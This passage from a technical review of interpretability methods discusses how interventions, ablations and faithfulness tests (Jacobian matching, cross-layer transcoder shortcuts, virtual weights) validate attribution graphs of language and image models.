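| Features for an initial D | Change little | Some, because the original MLPs could spread the effect to them |

If the only reported result is that suppressing one feature reduced the next, it provides almost no evidence about the original model. This is true even if every first step in a diagram is confirmed this way.

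### Testing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The interventions on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" test a circuit with several steps. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path computes the last digit of the answer. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate lookup-table features for adding those digits, and these lookup-table features promote features for sums ending in 5.

Another path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate less precise lookup-table features, which promote a feature for sums near 92. The graph also has a path of intermediate precision. Features for sums ending in 95 then combine the information about the last digit and the size, and the model answers 95.

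Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the ones-digit features on either number weakened the lookup features for 6 and 9, the features for sums ending in 5 and the features for sums ending in 95. The magnitude path stayed mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Suppressing the features for either number's approximate size weakened the magnitude path and left the ones-digit path unchanged.

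The lookup features were almost certain to weaken, since the ones-digit features feed them directly. The later results are better evidence. The features for the sum weakened several steps after the change, and removing the input to either path had little effect on the other.

The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the particular digits, because an explanation that fits one intervention can fail for another. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. It could have kept the tens digit from the magnitude path and added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18, which ends in 8. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should make it add the 6 to itself to get 12 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

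Both answers fit the broader claim that the two paths are separate, because the tens digit stayed the same while the ones digit changed. They do not show what the model does when it loses one of the digits. The graph implied only that 5 would lose support as the last digit, not which digit would replace it. The interventions also set features to negative values, which never occur in normal use, so the wrong digit may partly result from the intervention itself.

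Two other interventions spread the model's output probability over several numbers. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread it over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider band. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the feature for sums near 92 may account for the wider band. This fits the idea that the ones-digit path picks out one number from a range that the magnitude path supplies.

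### How well influence predicts the effects of interventions

A few successful case studies cannot show how often the edges of a graph are right. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to remove, one at a time, each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They measured how much each removal changed the model's next-token probabilities and tested how well three quantities predicted the change. Influence, which includes indirect paths, was the best predictor, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune nodes.

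They also measured how each removal changed the other features. Across the 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. Relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

The result is encouraging, particularly because it comes from removing single features rather than pushing whole groups to negative values. However, a ranking can be right even when the predicted sizes are wrong. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. A feature that raised another's activation when the graph implied it should lower it would still count as a success. The pairs also include features joined by direct edges, whose effects the method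 partly guarantees, so the result may overstate how well the graph predicts later steps.

*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], using 86 graphs from the project's case studies. In each graph, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, which gives 870 ordered pairs. They removed one feature at a time from the original model and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29.

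| Feature that the graph explains | Graphs | Average Spearman correlation | Range across graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the image stream | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 |
| In the text stream | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 |

These correlations are a little lower than the one for language, but the test was harder in one respect. The researchers subtracted the feature's contribution at a single layer and let the rest of the model run normally, without freezing attention, so the direct effects were less certain in advance. The same test gave average correlations of 0.62 on FLUX.1[dev] and 0.58 on SD3.5-medium, two other image generators.

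Pairs with similar influence sometimes had effects that differed by a factor of ten or more, especially when the influence was low or moderate. A researcher can use influence to choose which features to test, but it is too imprecise to replace the test for any particular edge. Results also varied across graphs, so a good average does not show that the graph being studied is reliable.

### Using an edited fact to find features

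An intervention can also help a researcher find features. In Circuit-Diff, described earlier, Friedman and Song edit a fact in Gemma-2 2B and look at which features change.

To test those features, they used constrained patching on the unedited model and compared the results with those from equally large sets of features chosen by influence, by activation or at random. A full edit changes the answer by a known amount, so they could express a patch's effect as a fraction of the edit's. For 9 to 11 of the 12 edits, depending on the size of the set, their features raised the new answer more than those chosen by influence.

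Suppressing the old answer went less well. With no minimum change required, Friedman and Song's features lowered its logit by 42.4, and features chosen by influence lowered it by 41.3. When they kept only features whose activation had changed by more than a threshold set on prompts about unedited facts, their method lowered the logit by 24.8, less than the 35.3 for the simpler method of choosing by influence. Single features rarely had much effect, which they attribute to a concept being split across several features.

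The method appears to locate the fact, but the location may be where the edit put it and not where the model originally stored such facts. In the example that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, many of the new features are at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10, and the editing method writes its changes at the subject in layers 3 to 10. The features that disappear are concentrated at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model was preparing to answer "Paris".

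Some of the features that an edit changes may be unrelated to any fact. Friedman and Song looked for features that recurred across 25 edits and found one that changed in 12 of them, although the edited facts had nothing in common. It is in one of the edited layers at the subject, and its examples have no clear theme. Friedman and Song suggest that it responds to the act of editing, and they recommend discounting features that recur like this. Edits are therefore useful for finding candidate features, but the evidence that a candidate matters comes from the later test on the unedited model.

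### Why a large effect can be misleading

Researchers often have to change feature values much more than the graph alone would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often used values well above its usual activation. In the DAG graph, suppressing the single feature for an A in second place had only a minor effect at −1 times its original value, but a clear effect at −5 times.

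They suspect that the features play the expected roles, but that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, other features may represent the same concept, and error nodes may carry some of it. This is plausible, but a large enough push in almost any direction can also disrupt a model, so an effect at −5 may be weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength. The same effect at zero would be much stronger evidence, because a sparse feature is zero on most tokens.

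Choosing the layers after seeing the results also inflates the reported effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The largest of many measurements would tend to exceed a typical one even if the path were irrelevant. Friedman and Song also reported each set of features at its most effective strength and end layer, but they did the same for the comparison sets, so their comparisons between sets are more reliable than the absolute effect sizes.

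Most interventions move a whole group of features at once. If suppressing six features lowers the answer, one of them might be responsible while the other five do nothing. The test also doesn't show which edges between this group and the next carry the effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of validation is very coarse. In principle, a graph implies a specific effect for each feature, at each layer, on every other feature, but most published tests check only the direction of a combined effect.

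Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change. An inactive feature may become active when a competing feature is suppressed, or a parallel path may produce the answer on its own. Kamath and colleagues found signs of this in attention, where they had to change many heads to stop the model repeating a name. A path can therefore be real even when suppressing it doesn't change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that a mechanism can be important without being necessary if several contribute to the same result.

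Measuring the intermediate features helps to distinguish compensation from a wrong path. If suppressing A reduces C as expected but the answer stays the same, something after C may have compensated. The researcher can then suppress the suspected alternative path alone, and then both paths together. If suppressing either path alone leaves the answer unchanged but suppressing both changes it, the two paths can probably substitute for each other. If C falls no more than A's direct effect on it would explain, something before C may still have compensated, but the simpler conclusion is that the traced path is wrong.

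Freezing attention also leaves out a feature's effect on where the heads attend, which could strengthen or cancel the effect shown in the graph. Repeating the intervention without freezing attention shows whether the path still matters when the whole model can respond.

### How the method of ablation changes the score

Researchers testing the same circuit on the same prompts can get very different results depending on how they disable components. The faithfulness ratio, for instance, measures how much of a behaviour survives when a researcher disables everything outside the circuit. The researcher can disable a component by setting its value to zero, replacing it with an average over many prompts, or copying in its value from another prompt.

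Joseph Miller and colleagues re-examined published circuits made mostly of attention heads. One of these circuits helps a model choose which of two people to name next. The original researchers had replaced the heads outside the circuit with average values and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, the average rose to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with some above 10,000%.

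Another circuit identified which sport an athlete plays. It worked when the rest of the model received average values, but its score fell to zero when the rest received values from other prompts. This is probably because averaging removes most of the information about the sport, while a value from another prompt supplies information about a different sport. Miller and colleagues do not think this disproves the original claim about where the model recalls the sport. They conclude that a circuit's score is meaningful only together with the method used to isolate it.

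Researchers testing an attribution graph must choose what values to give its features. Setting the "Texas" features to zero on the Dallas prompt tests whether the answer depends on them. Replacing them with the features for another state tests whether they determine which capital the model names. Setting them to negative values tests how the model responds to a signal it would not normally receive. These tests can give different results without contradicting one another, so researchers should report the values they used and why those values suit the claim.

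### What a fair test includes

Before running the intervention, the researcher should write down the features in each group, the range of layers, the value of each feature, and which later features they expect to rise, fall or stay the same. Subtracting the guaranteed direct effects in advance also helps, so that only the remaining change counts as evidence. If the layer or strength has to be chosen by trial and error, the researcher can choose it on some prompts and test the path on others.

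Predictions that an intervention will have no effect are especially useful, because a strong intervention would by itself tend to make them fail. *DifFRACT* describes a feature that fires on the word "dog" and has negative edges to features for cats. It predicts that reversing this feature on a dog prompt will not be enough to produce a cat, because other features will still represent the dog. None of the 36 images showed a cat. Suppressing only the other dog features produced one cat in 36 images, while making both changes together produced a cat in 36.1% of them. The intervention strengths differed between these conditions, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature.

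Control features show how much of the effect comes from intervening at all. They should match the tested features in number and layer, and intervening on them should change the model's activations by a similar amount. Multiplying every feature by −1 does not ensure this, because a weakly active control will change much less than a strongly active tested feature. If researchers search for the best strength or layer for the tested features, they should run the same search for the controls.

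The choice of control can change the conclusion drawn from an intervention. FLUX.1[schnell] often paints a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. *DifFRACT* tested eight prompts of this kind. Suppressing a feature for red gave the requested colour in 56.2% of images, and suppressing it together with three features chosen from its graph raised this to 82.1%. When the three graph features were replaced with three that often fire together with the red feature, the rate was 76.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the result with the graph features.

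The graph's advantage was greater precision. Its features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the alternative. An annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them. Without the second comparison, the graph would have seemed much better than it was at finding features that change the colour.

Testing a range of intervention strengths helps to separate a feature's normal role from the effects of an extreme intervention. The researcher should start with a small change to the feature's activation, then reduce it to zero, and only then try negative values. The case for the path is much stronger if the effect appears at small changes and grows steadily than if it appears only at −5. Controls should cover the same range. *DifFRACT* falls short here because most of its interventions used only one or two strengths.

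A report should describe failures in as much detail as successes. The answer of 91 is useful because it rules out a neat explanation that 98 alone would have encouraged. In the colour test, all 30 attempts to produce a blue strawberry with the graph features destroyed the object, apparently because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. The report should also give the number of paths and prompts tested, including those with no effect, so that readers can judge whether a successful intervention is typical or the best of many attempts.

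## Checking that the replacement computes the answer the same way

An intervention tests one path at a time, so it does not show whether the replacement model in general reaches its answers through the same steps as the original, a property researchers call *mechanistic faithfulness*. Accurate imitation does not establish this either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

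Two sorting programs can put every list in the same order using different algorithms, so a correct description of how one works would be wrong for the other. Chris Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that interpretability researchers took on this problem without much noticing when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An SAE's features are a valid description of a vector if they are readable and add up to it, but a transcoder can meet the same standard and still misdescribe the computation.

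The clearest examples come from toy models whose mechanism the researchers knew in advance.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's toy model has a single layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it recovered these neurons almost exactly.

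He then repeated one input, $\mathbf{p}$, until it made up 5% of the training data. It has a 1 in each of the first three positions and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that fires on $\mathbf{p}$ and writes $\mathbf{p}$ to the output:

$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. The model itself processes the three numbers separately, as it does with any input, and does nothing special with $\mathbf{p}$. The transcoder's ordinary features for those positions had also changed, so they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$.

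The transcoder memorises $\mathbf{p}$ because the memorised solution is sparser, with one active feature on $\mathbf{p}$ instead of the ordinary solution's three. Olah found that such *datapoint features* require both a repeated input and a penalty on active features, and that the product of the two determines how much the transcoder memorises.

An example with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ shows where the mechanisms differ. On (1, 1, 1), the datapoint feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.9, the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder's second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input.

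Language models memorise some texts, and a feature for a memorised text describes the model accurately. But the transcoder could also learn a feature for a text that the model has not memorised, if that text is common in the transcoder's training data. The two cases would look the same in an attribution graph.

### Matching the Jacobian

The error in this example appears in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when one input changes slightly. For the first three positions at $\mathbf{p}$, the Jacobians of the model and of the datapoint feature are

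$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore tried *Jacobian matching*, which adds the difference between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing the full tables for a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. Training can instead multiply both Jacobians by the same random vector $\mathbf{v}$ and compare the results, because the average of $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{TC}}\mathbf{v} \rVert^2$ over many random vectors is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three positions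 did not quite return to their correct form.

The transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian without learning the right mechanism, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on total activation, but they have a large effect on the Jacobian. The tanh penalty helps because it penalizes weakly active features more.

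An exact match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's may not be desirable. Suppose a model uses superposition to spread one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When that concept is active, the MLP's Jacobian contains one strong pattern for it and about nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles. A good transcoder should reproduce the strong pattern and leave out the weak ones. Olah calls his results very preliminary, and they come from one layer of a toy model.

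This makes it hard to say how much of the mismatch in real transcoders is a problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of only about 0.3 at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and some of that gap may be harmless blurring from superposition. But they also tested a baseline that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and needs no training. Across the late layers, it matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, so learning a dictionary did not improve faithfulness there by this measure.

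### A two-step network that turns into a lookup table

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can go wrong in another way, because its features can write to layers far beyond the one they read from. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

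The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, two of the four values are 1 and the answer is 2 − 1 = 1. Otherwise it is 0.

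Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each recognise one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detect that a pair is equal and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

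The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. In its attribution graph, the inputs would lead directly to the answer, and the intermediate values would appear to be a side effect.

An intervention exposes the mistake. When a and c are true and b and d are false, $e$ and $g$ are both 1 and the answer is 1. If a researcher sets $e$ to zero before the second layer reads it, the real network's answer drops to 0. In the CLT, nothing reads $e$, so the answer stays at 1.

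A per-layer transcoder (PLT) trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, and its second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as the real neuron does. The PLT could also have used a lookup table, because the residual stream still contained $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ at that point. But it had to compute the second layer's output from the second layer's input, while the CLT could compute it one layer early.

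That difference matters for Olah's argument that transcoders cannot diverge very far from the model's computation. A transcoder has to match the model's activations after every layer, with only one nonlinear step in between. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every operation, they would probably be using the same algorithm. The argument is reasonable for a PLT, though the absolute-value example shows that a single step can still differ. It is weaker for a CLT. In the XOR network, the CLT matched every value at both layers but still had the wrong cause for the last value.

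### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty given earlier charges an active feature according to its activation and the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with a decoder vector of length $n$ for each. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{n^2+n^2+n^2+n^2} = 2n$$

If the vector written to each layer has length $n$, four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of $4n$, while a single feature that writes to all four layers has a length of $2n$.

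The tanh function widens the gap. If a feature that writes to a single layer has a value of 1 inside the tanh, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Value inside each tanh | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | 1 | 0.76 |
| One feature writing to four layers | 2 | 0.96 |
| Four features, each writing to one layer | 1 | 3.05 |

Extending an existing feature to three more layers adds 0.20 to the penalty, compared with 2.29 for adding three features. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not penalize the extension at all. Using the correct steps does not lower the reconstruction loss either, because that loss depends only on the values at each layer and not on how the CLT produced them.

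One objection is that lookup tables need far more features than step-by-step computations. An expression that joins ten XORs needs 20 neurons like $e$ and one to combine them, but it is true for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input combinations, each of which would need its own entry. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts may be impractical for more complex computations. However, the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on the size of the dictionary. A large table adds little to the penalty if only one entry is active at a time, so its size is limited by how many features the dictionary can hold.

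They suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately for each layer, so that writing to four layers has a penalty of $4n$. Jakob Hansen, commenting on the work, reported trying this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and seeing little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The change also made the tanh harder to calibrate. The tanh may partly explain why the change made little difference. If the sum goes inside the tanh, one feature that writes to four layers has a value of 4 and a penalty of 0.999, which is still less than a third of the total penalty for four features.

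Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts, though shorter ones would still be possible within that range. It would also reduce the compute needed for training. In a model with 80 layers, an ordinary CLT needs a set of decoder vectors for each of 3,240 pairs of layers, compared with about 400 pairs if each feature can write to only five layers.

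### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs in real models take such shortcuts, their early layers should have more active features than later layers. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLTs often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features across layers, even though all their layers were trained together, as in a CLT. The unevenness therefore seems to come from the cross-layer design rather than the model's activations.

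Zhuo and colleagues found a milder pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Early layers got more features than the difficulty of reconstructing them would suggest, but the features were not concentrated in the first layers as they had been in GPT-2. Under their pooled ranking, the number of active features per layer peaked in the middle of the model, at 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, still received 13.8. The last layer received only 0.9 because features from earlier layers reconstructed much of its output. In the CLT they trained with JumpReLU, the number varied more between layers but peaked in the same place.

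Lange and colleagues also measured which layers' features contributed most to the top prediction in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They report using 60 prompts, although a figure caption gives 45. With PLTs, contributions built up roughly evenly from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, nearly all of them came from layers 0 and 1. Different groups trained the PLTs and the CLT, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

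Neither measurement proves that the CLTs skip steps. A feature that appears early and stays present through later layers would produce the same pattern, and a CLT is supposed to represent such a feature once. To find out whether a step is missing, a researcher has to look at what the later layers do.

Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example of an unfaithful CLT graph. In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it happens in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful in leaving it out. But the PLT graph doesn't prove that it happens, because PLTs are also imitations of the model.

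### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The most detailed disagreement concerns the MIT licence, a short software licence found in many code files. Lange and colleagues used both kinds of transcoder to trace how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

In the PLT graph, one late group of features promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they single out "sell". The verb features receive input from the verbs in the list, while the "sell" features receive input from features for "and/or" and for software licences. Words specific to the licence also have direct connections, which may reflect memorisation. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar even on a text it has memorised, and adds a small correction.

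The CLT graph also contains features that promote "sell" and one that fires on the commas in the list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify single words or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. If this graph is right, the model looks up a memorised sequence without using grammar.

The choice between them affects what to expect on other texts, so Lange and colleagues tested the verb features in the original model. The features fired in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Steering them at −0.7 times their strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a made-up licence with a similar list, steering also shifted the prediction from the present tense to forms such as "publishing".

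These results are good evidence that Gemma can use information about verb form at that point, in texts it could not have memorised. They make it unlikely that the feature is just an artefact of the PLT. They are weaker evidence about the memorised licence, because steering a feature shows that the model responds to a signal, but the model might still have reached "sell" without it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case. The CLT may also just lack this one feature, as any dictionary lacks some, for reasons unrelated to the loss.

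### When merging layers is a mistake

One purpose of a CLT is to merge layers. An earlier post in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that cross-layer features let a researcher "hop back" from a late layer to the layer where a feature first appeared, without tracing through a chain of copies. Such copies are likely because, in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks older information relative to newer additions. The model has to amplify information repeatedly to keep it readable, and a CLT can represent the whole series of amplifications as one feature. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in the norm in their 18-layer model.

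Amplification is hard to distinguish from a genuine intermediate step. Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions of the vectors that layers write. If an early layer and a later one write nearly the same vector, the later layer is probably strengthening the earlier result. If the vectors are close to perpendicular, the early layer has produced something different that the later layer transforms. In the XOR network, $e$ and the final answer have separate directions, so they are separate steps. "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" presumably also have separate directions, while successive Copenhagen features have similar ones.

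They also suggest cutting the connection between the two layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive the cut if the layers contribute to the same feature independently, and fail if the later layer depends on what the earlier one computed. The test gives a clear result in the XOR network, where each value has its own direction. The result is harder to interpret when a later layer amplifies an earlier signal, because the cut would weaken the behaviour even though no distinct step is missing. Comparing the directions is useful in that case.

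Researchers also disagree about when a skipped step matters. A critic of the XOR example would see little reason to object to the lookup table if it were right on every input. This critic proposed giving the network inputs other than 1 and −1, to see whether the CLT makes wrong predictions and whether the PLT does better.

On the other view, a trace is meant to show how the model got its answer, and two different methods can give the same answer on every input. For example, a program can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, and testing its answers can't reveal which one it uses.

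The views differ less when researchers want to change the model. Setting $e$ to zero creates a situation that no ordinary input produces, and the CLT predicts the wrong result. Anyone who wants to remove or repair a step has to account for this error, although it can be ignored if the goal is only to predict the network's answers. A claim that a model worked out an answer rather than just recalling it also depends directly on the intermediate steps.

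### Perturbing both models side by side

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test of faithfulness by making the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. At a single token position, they added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random vector, or changed an earlier feature. They regard changes to earlier features as the most realistic of the three. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones in each model and compared the two differences.

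One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length. The replacement's response was therefore, on average, about as large as the original's but pointed roughly 37 degrees away from it.

The disagreement grew over later layers. The direction of the response got worse gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. Part of the error in size may come from freezing normalisation rather than from the transcoder. When a change makes the residual stream vector longer, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model keeps using the old one.

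Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in magnitude, even though they reconstruct the original's activations more accurately. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the mechanism is more faithful.

CLTs and PLTs had broadly similar scores for direction. PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster, perhaps because they have more steps over which errors can build up. The test therefore does not show that CLTs are less faithful than PLTs, which is some reassurance. But an average over many changes could easily miss one skipped step on one prompt, and that might be the step a researcher wants to study.

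Interventions on particular paths usually test whether one group of features moves another up or down, which is much easier to predict than the whole response of a layer. Their many successes are therefore compatible with these results. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. A path that runs through most of the model therefore needs testing at several points.

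### Comparing a graph with a known mechanism

Researchers have already used other methods to partly explain a few mechanisms in real language models. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found MLP neurons that, for a wide range of starting years, together suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

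Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the same task with a CLT of about 590,000 features, with an average of 79 active on each token. The CLT's token accuracy was 59%. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers, and then measured which years each feature promoted as they varied the starting year.

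The CLT found relevant features, including some that fire just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One of these also responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the features did not divide the task as the neurons had. One in layer 8 promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it can support 62 as an answer even when the war began in 1790. Another acts only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and promotes years from about 10 to 30. A third promotes even years after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task.

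This does not establish that the CLT is unfaithful. Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, which favours those specialised for years near 11, while Hanna and colleagues' earlier study combined many prompts. Other features may cover other ranges, and together they could perform the same comparison. The measurements also covered only each feature's direct effect on the answer, one feature at a time.

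The replacement may also add numbers differently from the model. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate lookup features for different combinations of digits. According to the joint report, transcoders tend to "shatter" geometric structure in this way because their training preserves information but not the shape of the model's representation.

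Olah distinguishes between a transcoder that has the wrong mechanism and one that has the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated form. Many narrow features that together trace out a smooth curve may be an example of the second. They make the model harder to understand but do not necessarily mislead people about what a change would do. The lookup features for addition are misleading only if they predict the wrong result for some intervention or new input, and comparing graphs alone cannot settle whether they do. The comparison does mean that a graph full of lookup features is not enough to conclude that the model stores its sums in a table.

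### Training methods aimed at faithfulness

When Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2's final predictions as well as its activations, the replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original model's, but its graphs explained slightly less. They used per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the graphs' replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

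*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also trains PLTs and CLTs on the final predictions, and it describes a useful way to check them. A researcher can replace the MLPs under three conditions:

- Replace all of them, but let every transcoder read the original model's activations.
- Replace all of them, and let each transcoder read activations that include the errors of earlier ones.
- Replace one MLP at a time and leave the rest of the model alone.

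If each transcoder does exactly what its MLP does, the results should be similar in all three. A large difference suggests that the transcoders rely on one another's errors or on inputs the original model would not supply. Agreement is less informative, since even the lookup table for the XOR network would pass under every condition, because its values are correct on all 16 inputs.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds a related requirement into training. It compares a base model with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and trains transcoders to imitate how the MLPs changed when the model learned to reason. An extra *bridging loss* is meant to keep the imitation faithful inside the model. The researchers tested this by replacing some of the reasoning model's layers with layers that use the transcoders. Without the bridging loss, the error in the internal activations stayed low,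 but these mixed models' predictions became considerably worse. Activations can therefore be close to the originals on average and still differ in ways that affect later layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead tie the features to the model's own neurons. They found that the weights of features unlike any neuron stayed close to their random starting values, which suggests that training had not matched those features to anything specific in the MLP. They then changed the training to encourage alignment with neurons. The resulting features are sparse combinations of neurons, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. A researcher can see which neurons a feature stands for and test them in the original model. Because the method works within a single layer, it would not by itself stop a CLT from skipping a later layer.

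## From one prompt to a claim about the model

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token after one prompt. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how the model adds numbers or whether it plans what it writes. Researchers can support a broader claim by finding connections between features that hold on every prompt, or by repeating a trace and its interventions on many prompts and several models. Either way, they need to know how much the result depends on the prompts they chose.

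### Connections that hold on every prompt

As with the per-layer transcoders described earlier, part of the connection between two features depends only on the transcoder's weights and is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this fixed part a *virtual weight*. For a cross-layer transcoder, it is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

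Here $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target, and the other symbols are as in the edge formula. Multiplying the virtual weight by the source's activation gives the direct part of the edge on a particular prompt. The rest of the edge passes through attention heads.

A full table of virtual weights would in principle be a single circuit diagram for every prompt, but *interference* makes it very hard to read. The dictionary has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair has some weight between them. This weight can be large even if the two features are never active together, and then it never affects the output.

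For example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the features with the largest virtual weights connecting them to a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model. The list included another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee, but many others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

An attribution graph avoids interference from inactive source features because their activations are zero, which makes their edges zero too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their group's main reason for studying attribution graphs. They consider interference a central obstacle to moving from single examples to an account of the whole model.

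### Correcting the weights by co-activation

One remedy is to adjust each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together on real text. Ameisen and colleagues call the result *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA):

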